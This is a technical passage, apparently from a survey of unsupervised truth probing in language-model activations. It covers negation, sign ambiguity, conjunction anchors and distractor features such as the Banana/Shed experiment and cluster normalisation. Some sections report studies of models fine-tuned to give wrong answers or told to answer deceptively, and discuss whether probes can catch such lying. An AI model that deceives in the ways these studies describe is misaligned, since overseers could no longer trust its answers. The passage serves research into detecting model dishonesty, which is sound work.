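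These differences in the prompt don't affect whether an answer is true, and Farquhar and colleagues call them irrelevant. But a warning about myths could well change what the model computes on a dataset of myths. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that asking a model to assess correctness changes the direction a supervised probe learns, and can help the probe transfer between factual tasks. So the better prompts may have made truth easier to find, but a user without labels can't tell which prompt did so.

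Some prompt changes don't have this effect. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained supervised probes on simple facts and applied them to exam questions that followed five worked examples. Making three of the five examples wrong hardly changed the results.

Changes to the statement itself reduce probe performance more. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos and stray punctuation to statements, rearranged them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered version, so a drop in AUROC means that the activations separate true from false less well. With Llama 3.1 8B, probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple unaltered statements, but AUROC fell as the statements became less like ordinary text. It fell about as steeply on exam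 questions the model answers correctly. Translation lowered AUROC even though the translated sentences were no less predictable to the model than the originals. Some of the loss may come from machine translation errors or typos that obscure the meaning, but the pattern held for ten models and four datasets.

This makes invariance hard to use as a constraint. Mild rewordings exclude few surface features, while drastic ones exclude more but also require the probe to give consistent answers on texts where the activations no longer clearly show what is true.

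A probe trained on one wording can fail when the wording changes even slightly. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes an "honesty direction" in models fine-tuned to give wrong answers. Its AUROC was at least 0.9997 on the original questions in all five models, but between 0.52 and 0.59 on rewordings. For Llama 3.1 8B, replacing individual words lowered AUROC about as much (to 0.587) as translating the question into another language and back (to 0.579). If the direction had partly followed meaning, we would expect the milder change to lower AUROC less. Fine-tuning may have tied the direction to the exact questions, so probes might handle rewording better in models without this fine-tuning.

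### What happens when a statement contains "not"

Negation is the more demanding test, because a probe has to reverse its answer after a tiny change in the text. Levinstein and Herrmann trained supervised probes, each a small neural network, on LLaMA 30B. The training statements covered various topics and contained few negations. The researchers then tested the probes on a topic they had left out, with and without "not". In a second round, they added the plain version of the test topic and labelled negations from the other topic. These are the accuracies in percent:

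| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Second round | Companies | Negated companies | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 | 72.2 | 55.5 | 56.7 |
| Fourth from last | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 | 76.6 | 46.0 | 62.9 |
| Eighth from last | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 | 74.2 | 43.1 | 59.6 |

Five of the six first-round results on negations are below 50%. A probe that ignored "not" would get about 18% on negated facts, because it would get each one wrong whenever it got the plain version right. The real probes fall between that and handling negation correctly. The poor second-round results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the tests on negated facts added only 550 negations to roughly 16,000 plain statements, so a probe could get the negations wrong with little penalty.

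Levinstein and Herrmann also trained CCS on pairs made of a statement and its negation. Its loss was low, between 0.003 and 0.013, but its accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At two of the three layers, the probe had learned to detect negation. At the fourth-from-last layer, it gave plain statements an average score of 0.990 and negated ones 0.012, whether or not they were true.

Mean subtraction would largely have prevented this for a linear probe. After the subtraction, a linear probe's average score is the same for plain and negated statements, so barring extreme outliers, it can't give nearly all plain statements high scores and nearly all negated ones low scores. The probes behind these figures, however, had a hidden layer of 100 units, which can detect differences that remain after the averages match. Levinstein and Herrmann report similar outcomes for the other variants they tried, but this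 explanation would not apply to a linear variant.

### A general direction and a polarity-dependent one

In 2024 Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler argued that probes trained on plain statements fail on negated ones because models represent truth along two directions in activation space. One direction separates true from false in any sentence. The other also separates them, but true and false switch sides when the sentence contains "not".

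*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) gives a simple way to compute the general direction $t_G$ and the polarity-dependent direction $t_P$. Each fact appears in four forms: affirmed and true, affirmed and false, negated and true, negated and false. Let $t_A$ be the average activation for true affirmed sentences minus the average for false ones, and let $t_N$ be the same difference for negated sentences. Then $t_G$ is proportional to $t_A + t_N$, and $t_P$ is proportional to $t_A - t_N$.

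We can see what follows by extending the earlier toy model. Let $s$ be $1$ for a true sentence and $-1$ for a false one, and let $a$ be $1$ for an affirmed sentence and $-1$ for a negated one. Apart from topic and noise, suppose the activation is

$$\phi = s\,t_G + sa\,t_P + a\,m$$

where $m$ is the direct effect of the word "not". The product $sa$ records whether the claim would be true with the "not" taken out. "Paris is not in Australia" is true, so $s = 1$, but "Paris is in Australia" is false, so $sa = -1$.

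Among affirmed sentences the two features always coincide, so a probe trained on those alone learns the mixture $t_G + t_P$. If the two directions are perpendicular, its score on a negated sentence is

$$s\left(|t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2\right)$$

plus a constant. The probe transfers to negations if the general part is longer, fails if the parts are equal, and gets everything backwards if the polarity-dependent part is longer.

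Poulis and colleagues measured both parts at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and the results fit this prediction. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about a third, and by the middle layers the general direction dominated. Probes trained on affirmative sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" separated true ones from false ones almost perfectly from layer 4 on. On the negated versions, their AUROC was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, but they handled negation well by the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a stage of the model's processing rather than a lasting feature of how it represents truth.

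The account also reconciles two results that seem to conflict. Haller and colleagues found that negation did not reduce separation at all when they trained a non-linear probe on the negated statements. The activations evidently separate true negations from false ones, but along a different direction from the one that works for affirmed sentences, so Levinstein and Herrmann's probes could miss the separation.

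More capable models seem to rely less on the polarity-dependent direction. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmed statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes transferred on no topics for Llama-2-7B, four each for Llama-2-13B and Llama 3.1 8B, five for Llama 3.1 70B, and all six for the instruction-tuned version of the 70B model. They therefore attribute the failures to the language model rather than the probe. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe barely better than chance would pass, and they used only one layer per model. For Llama 3.1 8B that was layer 12, where the two directions are about equally strong, so part of the apparent effect of capability may come from the choice of layer.

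Bürger and colleagues built a probe that uses both directions. According to *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), it fits one direction to truth labels and another to polarity labels, then classifies each statement by its position along the two. Polarity labels are easy to produce, since anyone can see whether a sentence contains "not", but the probe still requires truth labels. Bao and colleagues found that this probe behaved much like a plain difference in means on Llama 3.1 8B.

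Pairing a statement with its negation can isolate the general direction without truth labels. Both $s$ and $a$ change sign between the two, so their product stays the same and $t_P$ drops out of the difference. This leaves $2s\,t_G + 2m$, and mean subtraction removes the $m$. With pairs such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain", the difference still contains $t_P$ because both sentences are affirmed. Negation helps only if the general direction is strong enough to find, and in an older model such as LLaMA 30B it may not have been. Schouten and Bloem recovered the shared structure of truth and polarity in Llama-2-7b by extending contrast-consistent probing to several features at once.

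### Measuring consistency under negation

Researchers can also use negation to test a CCS probe after training. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) did this in 16 models in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, using harmful statements such as stereotypes instead of factual errors. They paired each harmful statement with a safe one, either its direct negation or a separately worded opposite, and added "Yes" or "No" to both. A CCS probe then gives four probabilities: $p^+$ and $p^-$ for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and $\bar p^+$ and $\bar p^-$ for the harmful one.

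Their contradiction index measures how far the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

$$\text{CI} = p^+\bar p^+ + p^-\bar p^-$$

If the probe gives "Yes" 0.92 after the safe statement and 0.14 after the harmful one, with "No" getting the remainder each time, the index is $0.92 \times 0.14 + 0.08 \times 0.86 \approx 0.20$. A second measure, polar consistency, compares accepting the safe statement with rejecting the harmful one:

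$$\text{PC} = \tfrac12\left[(p^+ - \bar p^-)^2 + (p^- - \bar p^+)^2\right]\cdot \text{sign}(p^+ - \bar p^+)\cdot\text{sign}(\bar p^- - p^-)$$

Values just above zero are good, and negative values mean the probe's preference depends on whether the text ends in "Yes" or "No". A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything also scores zero, so the measure should be read alongside the contradiction index, which would be 0.5 for such a probe.

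As a control, the researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", so the two statements no longer contradicted each other. In the larger models, this changed polar consistency by 0.274 and the contradiction index by 0.322 on average. Switching between negated and separately worded pairs changed them by only 0.030 and 0.073. So the probes respond to the meaning of "not", not just to the presence of an extra word. The comparison covers only cases where the probe separated harmful from safe statements with at least 62.5% accuracy, and selecting those cases requires labels.

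Neither measure shows which statement the probe favours. Swapping the safe and harmful statements throughout leaves both values unchanged, so a probe that endorses every stereotype can be as consistent as one that rejects them all.

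## What can tell "true" from "false" without labels?

Negation constraints can't show which group is the true one, because they treat "true" and "false" alike. Let $f$ be a probe that gives every statement and its negation opposite answers, and let $g = 1 - f$ be the probe that reverses all of $f$'s answers. Then

$$g(\neg x) = 1 - f(\neg x) = f(x) = 1 - g(x)$$

so $g$ satisfies every negation constraint that $f$ does. This is sign ambiguity: a method without labels finds a direction, but not which end of it means "true".

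In CCS, changing a probe's weights from $\theta$ to $-\theta$ and its constant from $b$ to $-b$ turns every output $p$ into $1-p$. By Theorem 2, this reversal leaves the symmetrised loss unchanged. The other classical conditions also don't determine which label means "true". Two independent views fit the label and its opposite equally well, a gap between clusters doesn't show which cluster is true, and a probe whose output is unaffected by rewording remains unaffected after reversal. Only one bit of information is missing, but without it nobody can distinguish a probe that is right 90% of the time from one that is wrong 90% of the time.

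### Groups without names

Statisticians know this problem as label switching. It arises in mixture models, which treat data as coming from several overlapping groups. With two groups, the density of an observation $y$ is

$$p(y) = \eta\, d(y \mid m_1) + (1-\eta)\, d(y \mid m_2)$$

where $\eta$ is the share of group 1, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ describe the groups, for example by their means. Swapping $m_1$ with $m_2$ and $\eta$ with $1-\eta$ gives the same density for every $y$, so no amount of data can favour one naming over the other. With $k$ groups there are $k!$ equally good namings. *Statistical inference for association studies in the presence of binary outcome misclassification* (2023) covers a case close to truth probing, in which the real yes-no outcome is hidden and the recorded one is sometimes wrong. The likelihood then has $2! = 2$ peaks, one for each way of naming the hidden groups.

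According to *Introduction to finite mixtures* (2017), we can learn from the data the share of, for example, the group with the largest variance, but not the share of "group 1". A name is meaningful only with a description that picks out one group. For "true", that description must fit the true statements, not fit the false ones, and be checkable without labels. "The larger cluster" fails because some datasets contain mostly false statements. *An Overview of Mixture Models* (2008) cites statistical work that got "disturbing" results from various ordering rules of this kind on a mixture of three bell curves.

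Naming the groups may still leave other signs undetermined. In models that combine groups with directions, *Overfitting Bayesian Mixtures of Factor Analyzers with an Unknown Number of Components* (2017) shows that the directions can still flip sign after the groups are put in a consistent order. CCS has a simple version of this problem because it starts from random weights. Two runs can find the same direction with opposite signs, and averaging their weights would cancel them out.

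### Conjunction breaks the symmetry

In an appendix to their 2022 paper, Burns and colleagues propose a way to tell which cluster is the true one without labels. Suppose a probe puts statements A and B in opposite clusters. If the clusters separate true statements from false ones, exactly one of the two is true, so "A and B" is false and "A or B" is true. The cluster where the probe puts "A and B" is therefore the false one, and the cluster where it puts "A or B" is the true one.

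A truth table shows why this works when negation doesn't:

| A | B | Not A | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true |
| true | false | false | false | true |
| false | true | true | false | true |
| false | false | true | false | false |

Now swap "true" and "false" in every cell. The "not A" column is still the opposite of the A column, so it is still a correct table for negation. But the "and" column now contains "true" whenever A or B does, which makes it the table for "or". In symbols, if $f$ handles conjunctions correctly, its reverse gives

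$$g(A \wedge B) = 1 - f(A)f(B) = 1 - (1-g(A))(1-g(B))$$

which equals 1 when either $g(A)$ or $g(B)$ does. A reversed probe therefore treats "and" as "or", and this exposes it.

Only the two middle rows, where A and B have different truth values, show which cluster is the true one. If A and B have the same truth value, their conjunction and disjunction have it too, so all four statements land in one cluster, whether that cluster is true or false. Some other compounds never help. The truth value of "At least two of A, B and C are true" flips whenever all three parts flip, just as a negation flips with the statement it negates. "Exactly one of A and B is true" would be informative for every pair, because it is true when A and B are in different clusters and false when they are in the same one.

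The anchor can work even when many statements are in the wrong cluster. Suppose half the statements are true and the probe puts each one in the right cluster with probability $a$, with independent errors. For a pair from opposite clusters, the conjunction is true with probability $a(1-a)$. At 70% accuracy, 79% of these conjunctions are false. At 50% accuracy, 75% are still false, because two random statements are seldom both true. If the probe can classify compound statements, a majority vote over many pairs should therefore determine the sign.

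A more serious problem is that the words "and" and "or" may shift the activation along the probe's direction, as "Yes" and "No" do in contrast pairs. Since the conjunctions in this test should all be false and the disjunctions all true, the test can't separate the effect of the word from the effect of truth. Comparing conjunctions only with each other avoids this. A conjunction of one statement from cluster P and one from cluster Q should score like a conjunction of two statements from Q if P is the true cluster, and like a conjunction of two from P if Q is.

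### Can models and probes handle compound statements?

The anchor requires the model to evaluate compound statements as it reads them, and a probe trained on simple statements to work on compound ones. Burns and colleagues describe the anchor as possible in principle but did not use it in their evaluations.

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked seven models to judge factual statements as true or false. These are the accuracies of the models' answers under a neutral prompt, in percent:

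| Model | Simple affirmative | "And" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97 | 93 | 53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98 | 95 | 90 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 96 | 78 | 63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98 | 94 | 81 |
| Mistral 7B | 96 | 89 | 82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 97 | 94 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 94 | 90 | 55 |

Disjunctions are much harder, and three of the models do barely better than chance on them. Reading "either A or B" as "A or B but not both" would probably have too small an effect to explain this. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark made each half of a disjunction true with probability $1 - 1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.29$, so that half of the disjunctions were true. Both halves are then true in about 9% of cases. If Long and colleagues' data have similar proportions, the stricter reading would lower accuracy by at most nine percentage points. It would not affect the anchor, because exactly one member of each of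 its pairs should be true. With small models, it seems safer to rely on "and".

Probes show the same difference. Bao and colleagues trained four kinds of supervised probe on simple statements in Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on conjunctions and disjunctions of the same facts. All four kinds transferred by the same lenient standard as before (an AUROC above 0.5), but did notably worse on disjunctions for three of the six topics. Poulis and colleagues found that, at layer 25 of the same model, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" transfers well to conjunctions of two such sentences.

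Transfer gets worse when a statement requires more steps. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on claims about how many of two cities are in a given country. Its AUROC on claims about five cities was only 0.57. A probe trained on the five-city claims reached 0.82, so the activations contained the answer along a different direction. An anchor should therefore use short compounds.

The best layer can also change. In Llama 3.1 8B, Long and colleagues' probes peaked at layer 14 on simple statements and at layer 16 on a mixture of compound statements and more varied facts. On the same mixture in Gemma 2 9B, an ordinary linear probe fluctuated from layer to layer, while the probe that separates truth from polarity was steadier. This fits Bürger and colleagues' report in *Truth is Universal* that the general truth direction transfers reasonably well to new types of statement.

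These probes were all trained with labels, and the experiments measure transfer, not the anchor. But choosing a sign is much easier than classifying statements. Even a poor classifier that ranks conjunctions only slightly better than chance can show which end is "true", given enough pairs.

### Tautologies, arithmetic and known facts

The conjunction anchor still uses outside knowledge of what "and" and "or" mean. Someone who swapped the meanings of "and" and "or", and also those of "true" and "false", would never run into a contradiction. The anchor replaces labelled examples with the meanings of two words, so it is fair to compare it with other low-effort sources of the missing bit.

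Tautologies are the closest alternative. "Paris is in France or Paris is not in France" is true whatever the facts are, and replacing "or" with "and" makes it false. This applies the same anchor to a statement and its negation, so choosing pairs doesn't require trusting the probe's clusters. However, such sentences are rare in ordinary text, and a model may process them differently.

A computer can label arithmetic statements, so popular misconceptions don't affect the labels. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on single-operation equations such as "37 + 15 = 52", with false answers that were off by at most 10. At layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B, these probes reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements about cities, including negations and conjunctions. The average rose to 1.0 when the prompt asked the model to evaluate the statement. Probes trained on two-operation equations transferred weakly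 without such a prompt but reached 0.96 with one. For simple facts, arithmetic can therefore be used to train a whole probe as well as to choose a probe's sign.

Known facts are just as easy to collect, but truth in one domain may lie along a different direction from truth in another. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) compared probes trained on different tasks and found that most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. But two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, so 0.4 would be a strong relationship. If the cosine is positive, known facts from one task are likely to give the right sign for the other.

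The main risk in using an anchor from one domain to label clusters in another is that the two domains' truth directions may be opposed. Marks and Tegmark found that in Llama-2-13B, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separate in opposite directions, so an anchor from one would swap the true and false labels on the other. In the 70B model, both separate in the same direction. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that models have both general and domain-specific truth directions. If so, an anchor from one domain could give the right sign for the general direction but the wrong sign for a domain-specific one.

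There may also be more than two groups to name. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* reports, from tests on 16 models, that they do not represent truth and falsehood as exact opposites and that they have a third signal for statements that are neither, such as claims about invented cities. Three groups can be named in six ways, so one bit would no longer be enough to pick the right naming. If a probe separates true statements from everything else, an anchor can identify the true side, but the other side will contain both falsehoods and claims the model has no basis for judging.

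### A coherent mistake passes the test

Suppose someone believes that humans use only a tenth of their brains and rejects "22+59=237". They will reject the conjunction of the two claims and accept the disjunction, as the anchor requires. But both claims are false, so the disjunction is false too. If a probe follows this person's opinions, the anchor will show which end means "accepted", but it won't show that the accepted statements are true.

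The same holds for any set of opinions that obeys the truth table. We can assign truth values to $n$ simple statements in $2^n$ ways and use those values to work out the truth values of compound statements. Each assignment satisfies the rules for "not", "and" and "or", including the one that gets every simple statement wrong.

Conjunction can therefore expose a crude liar, who reverses every answer, but not someone who is sincerely mistaken. When Long and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B to answer deceptively, it got only 10% of simple affirmative statements and 25% of conjunctions right. Reversing the answers to both simple statements and conjunctions breaks the rule for "and", so this anchor would probably detect the reversal. Another anchor without labels, orienting a probe by its agreement with the model's answers, would give the wrong sign here.

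Popular opinion passes too, even though majorities aren't always coherent. Suppose 60% of people believe A, 40% believe B, and each person is consistent. At most 40% believe both and at least 60% believe at least one, so the majority rejects "A and B" and accepts "A or B", just as logic requires if A is true and B is false. Majority opinion can break the rules of logic only when the majority accepts both statements or rejects both. For example, if 60% believe A, 60% believe B and the two beliefs are unrelated, only 36% believe both, so the majority accepts each statement but rejects "A and B". This hardly ever happens with widely shared beliefs, because if 90% of people accept each of two unrelated claims, 81% still accept both.

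Models seem to represent more than one set of opinions. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) describes earlier work in which linear probes accurately decoded beliefs from two perspectives.

### How evaluations choose the sign

Researchers have mostly avoided the problem by using the test labels. Burns and colleagues scored each set of predictions and its reverse, then kept the higher accuracy. Fry and colleagues did the same, and acknowledge in a footnote that this step is supervised. Other evaluations use labelled data to choose the sign or report the higher of the two possible AUROCs.

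This is reasonable for measuring how well a direction separates true from false, but it overstates what a user without labels would get. If an anchor picks the right sign with probability $s$ and the correctly oriented probe has accuracy $a$, the expected accuracy is

$$sa + (1-s)(1-a)$$

For the average CCS accuracy of 71%, this gives 67% with an anchor that works nine times in ten, and 50% with a coin toss. (A later section works out how much a single labelled example would help.)

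Taking the better score also raises the scores of useless probes. On 400 balanced test questions, pure guessing would average 52% instead of 50%, and the scores of the random probes discussed earlier rise much more.

The better-of-two rule is most misleading when it hides a reversal between datasets. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) lists the published accuracies of supervised probes trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" ones: 0.07 for Llama-2-13B and 0.55 for the 70B model. The rule would turn these into 0.93 and 0.55, so the 13B probe, which gets almost everything backwards, would look far better than the 70B probe. A classifier that sees only the wording scores 0.00 on the same test, which the rule would turn into 1.00. This classifier presumably learns that a statement is true when the larger number comes first.

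The 2022 transfer results could contain reversals like this, because Burns and colleagues describe choosing the better labelling for "a given test set". If they chose separately for each transfer test, a probe trained on Amazon reviews could have scored true answers high on some datasets and low on others, and still have averaged 71.8%. Fixing the sign once on the training data and keeping it for every test would show whether this happened.

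## Do unlabelled probes pick the most prominent feature?

An anchor can show which end of a direction means "true", but this helps only if the direction tracks truth. CCS and contrast PCA both favour directions with high variance, so they could pick an irrelevant feature instead of truth if that feature is more salient, meaning that it accounts for more of the variance in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by planting such a feature.

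### Banana or Shed

They made a contrast pair from each film review, with one version ending "the sentiment of this example is positive" and the other ending "negative". They then added the word "Banana" to both versions for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest, so the added word carries no information about the review. They read Chinchilla-70B's activations at the last token in layer 30 of 80, and ran each method with 50 random seeds.

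Without the extra words, CCS, contrast PCA and k-means all classified sentiment well. With them, accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Contrast PCA and k-means separated the Banana texts from the Shed texts instead. CCS recovered the word with 100% accuracy on many seeds but not on others, although the seeds differed only in the probe's starting weights.

Burns and colleagues kept only the run with the lowest loss. That rule would not reliably help here, because a perfect detector of the added word has the same loss as a perfect detector of sentiment (Theorem 1).

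The activations still contained the sentiment. In a plot of the three directions with the most variance, the texts split clearly by added word and less clearly by sentiment. Results on DBpedia, where the task is to name a text's topic, also fit an explanation based on salience. The right answer lay along the direction with the most variance, and the added word lay along the direction with the second most. Contrast PCA and k-means mostly found the right answer, while CCS sometimes found the added word.

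The effect also varied between models. T5-11B behaved much like Chinchilla on film reviews and on yes-no questions about passages, though its accuracy was lower overall. With T5-11B on DBpedia, every unsupervised method stayed near chance, even though a supervised probe could solve the task. The random words had less effect on a version of T5-11B fine-tuned to follow instructions, but CCS probes trained from some seeds still detected them.

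### Why the word doesn't cancel

This result is puzzling, because both halves of a pair end in the same word. Add the word to the toy model from the first section, with $w_i = 1$ for Banana and $w_i = -1$ for Shed:

$$\phi(x_i^+) = q_i + w_i b + e + s_i t, \qquad \phi(x_i^-) = q_i + w_i b - e - s_i t$$

The word's contribution $w_i b$ cancels in the difference between the halves, just as the review's topic does. A linear probe should therefore be unable to use the word.

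Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, offer an explanation. A model may represent combinations of features along directions of their own, as well as the features themselves. One such combination is the exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two things is true. Take "the text ends in Banana" and "the stated sentiment is positive", and let $c$ be the direction for their combination:

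| End of the text | Word | Stated sentiment | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | $+b$ | $+e$ | $+c$ |
| negative. Banana | $+b$ | $-e$ | $-c$ |
| positive. Shed | $-b$ | $+e$ | $-c$ |
| negative. Shed | $-b$ | $-e$ | $+c$ |

The exclusive-or is true in the two middle rows, where the combination is $-c$. Now subtract the second row from the first and the fourth from the third. The differences are $2e + 2c$ for Banana and $2e - 2c$ for Shed. The word itself has cancelled, but its combination with the stated sentiment has not. Mean subtraction removes the $2e$, since it is the same for every pair. It leaves the $c$ terms alone, because they average to zero over the dataset. With truth included, the difference for pair $i$ is

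$$2 s_i t + 2 w_i c$$

So the added word now appears in the same form as truth. If $t$ and $c$ are perpendicular, they contribute variances of $4|t|^2$ and $4|c|^2$, and contrast PCA finds the direction with the larger variance. With $|t| = 1$ and $|c| = 1.5$, the variances are 4 and 9, so the probe detects Banana instead of truth. The probe is also consistent, since its score in one half of a pair is the opposite of its score in the other half.

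More generally, the word cancels only if changing "negative" to "positive" has the same effect on the activation whichever word follows. Any systematic difference in that effect leaves a signal the probe can detect.

Truth is also a combination of features, so we can't avoid the problem by assuming that models don't represent combinations. For example, "The sentiment is positive" is true when the stated sentiment matches the review's, so its truth depends on both the review and the answer. CCS couldn't find truth in a model that represented no such combinations.

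Laurito and colleagues also allow for a combination of the word with truth, which adds a term $2 s_i w_i d$ to the difference. A probe along $d$ would classify every Banana review correctly and every Shed review wrongly, or the reverse. Its accuracy would be 50% on both sentiment and the added word. This might explain why some CCS seeds gave probes that tracked neither, though nobody seems to have checked.

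### Do models really represent such combinations?

*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024) reports that linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B detected the exclusive-or of quite arbitrary features almost perfectly. One example combined whether a statement began with "Alice:" or "Bob:" with whether it contained "not". Samuel Marks, who ran the experiments and co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, reports that he was wrong to doubt that models combine features with no obvious connection, such as whether a text's last word is Banana and whether it calls a review positive.

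The right baseline for these probes is 75%, because a probe that detects "either or both" agrees with the exclusive-or in three of the four cases. After Marks shuffled the model's weights, the probe for "Alice" and "not" no longer beat this baseline. The combinations therefore seem to depend on what the model has learned, not just on its having thousands of dimensions.

They may not exist for every pair of features, however. A reader who tried to replicate the result on a different model, using "Alice" and the sentiment of Amazon reviews, got above 90% accuracy on each feature but at most 75% on their exclusive-or. Another reader suggested that features interfere with each other. If two features use some of the same parts of the model, the model will represent each slightly differently when the other is present, and a probe can use that difference to detect their exclusive-or.

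A small network helps explain how an exclusive-or can arise as a by-product. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network to compute "and" for every pair of 100 on-off inputs, of which only three were on at a time. There were 4,950 pairs but only 1,000 neurons, so the pairs had to share neurons. Each neuron multiplied every input by one of two weights, typically 0.1 and −0.25. It then added up the results and a small constant, and output the total, or zero if the total was negative.

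For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups, depending on which weight each input gets. With a constant of 0.05, and ignoring the other 98 inputs, their outputs are:

| Inputs that are on | $n_1$ (0.1, 0.1) | $n_2$ (0.1, −0.25) | $n_3$ (−0.25, 0.1) | $n_4$ (−0.25, −0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
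| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum $4(n_1 - n_2 - n_3 + n_4)$ is 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise, so it computes "and". But the same neurons also give

$$\text{exclusive-or} = \tfrac{20}{3}\,(n_2 + n_3 - 2n_4)$$

which a linear probe can read off, although nobody trained the network to compute it. Newgas points out that other choices of readout weights produce any other truth table for the two inputs.

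The exclusive-or is relatively faint, though. Reading it takes weights of up to 13.3 on these groups, while reading the first input alone takes weights no larger than 4. We should therefore expect combinations to be less salient than the features they combine. This doesn't ensure that a probe will pick truth over the exclusive-or, because truth in a contrast pair is also a combination, and the plain features that might be more salient than both have cancelled out.

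The experiment also gave the added word a large advantage. The word came at the end of the text, where the researchers read the activations, while the model had to gather the sentiment from a whole review. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a real dataset is unlikely to contain such a drastic feature.

### Normalising each cluster separately

If the added word survives because its effects average to zero over the whole dataset, one remedy is to take the average over Banana texts and Shed texts separately. Someone who knew about the words could do this by hand, much as Burns and colleagues did for different datasets and prompt wordings. Laurito and colleagues propose a way to do it for features nobody has noticed, which they call cluster normalisation:

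1. Collect the activations for both halves of every contrast pair.
2. Average the two halves of each pair.
3. Run a clustering algorithm on these averages. They use HDBSCAN, which chooses the number of clusters itself.
4. Within each cluster, subtract the mean from the "positive" halves and divide by their standard deviation. Do the same separately for the "negative" halves.
5. Train CCS or contrast PCA on the result as usual.

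The second step is the clever one. In the toy model, the average of the two halves is

$$\tfrac12\left[\phi(x_i^+) + \phi(x_i^-)\right] = q_i + w_i b$$

Everything that reverses between the halves has cancelled, including truth. The clustering can therefore see the added word but can't group the pairs by whether the "positive" half is the true one, at least not through $t$. Suppose it puts the Banana pairs in one cluster and the Shed pairs in another. Every difference in the Banana cluster contains the same $2e + 2c$, so subtracting the cluster's mean removes both parts. In the Shed cluster it removes $2e - 2c$. If each cluster has as many positive reviews as negative ones, the differences that remain are $2s_i t$, as they would be without the added words. (Any combination of the word with truth also remains.)

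The researchers tested the method on film reviews with random words added, using layer 24 of Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. They trained on 70% of the reviews and tested on the rest. These are the accuracies on sentiment:

| Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Contrast PCA | 0.51 | 0.81 |

A supervised probe reached an accuracy of 0.94, so cluster normalisation closed more than half of the gap between each method and supervised training. It also helped consistently across six models and four depths. The test was fairly strict, because the researchers applied cluster normalisation only during training. At test time they used ordinary normalisation, reasoning that a useful probe should work on texts that belong to none of the training clusters.

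The method depends on the pair averages containing no information about truth. Laurito and colleagues say this seems to hold in practice but needs more study. It could fail for film reviews, where "positive" is the right answer exactly when the review is positive, because the review is part of $q_i$, which survives the averaging. If the clustering grouped the reviews by sentiment, the same answer would be right for every review in a cluster, and subtracting the cluster's mean would remove truth as well. The results suggest that this mostly didn't happen here, probably because the clusters mainly reflected the added words.

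They also acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a model's knowledge from what a simulated character would say. They tested this on true and false claims that include common misconceptions. Contrast PCA was right 66% of the time with a plain prompt and 79% when the prompt warned against common myths. Cluster normalisation left both figures unchanged. The toy model suggests why it can't help with rival opinions. If "this is what people would say" reverses between the two halves, it cancels in the average just as truth does, so the clustering can't detect it.

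### More realistic distractors

Canavan and colleagues tested whether features that could plausibly occur in real data cause the same trouble. They gave Llama 3.1 8B grade-school maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the claim that the first solution is more correct than the second. In each experiment they attached one extra feature to a randomly chosen solution, so that the feature had no relation to correctness:

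- **Sycophancy:** the prompt includes a line such as "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is 18", which agrees with the chosen solution.
- **Punctuation:** the chosen solution has extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops.
- **Tense:** the chosen solution is in the past or future tense.

The sycophancy cue lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. The punctuation cue left most methods within 5 points of their accuracy on the unmodified problems, and the tense cue left most within 2. The researchers suggest that sycophancy lowers accuracy more because it is more salient to the model. This is plausible, but they infer the salience from the drop in accuracy. A direct test would measure how much variance each cue adds to the differences between the halves.

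The sycophancy result may also have another explanation. A professor's answer is normally good evidence, and the model has no information that this professor is right only half the time. The professor's answer may therefore have changed the model's own assessment of the solutions, and a probe could then follow that assessment faithfully and still lose accuracy. This explanation does not apply to exclamation marks, which are not evidence about which answer is correct.

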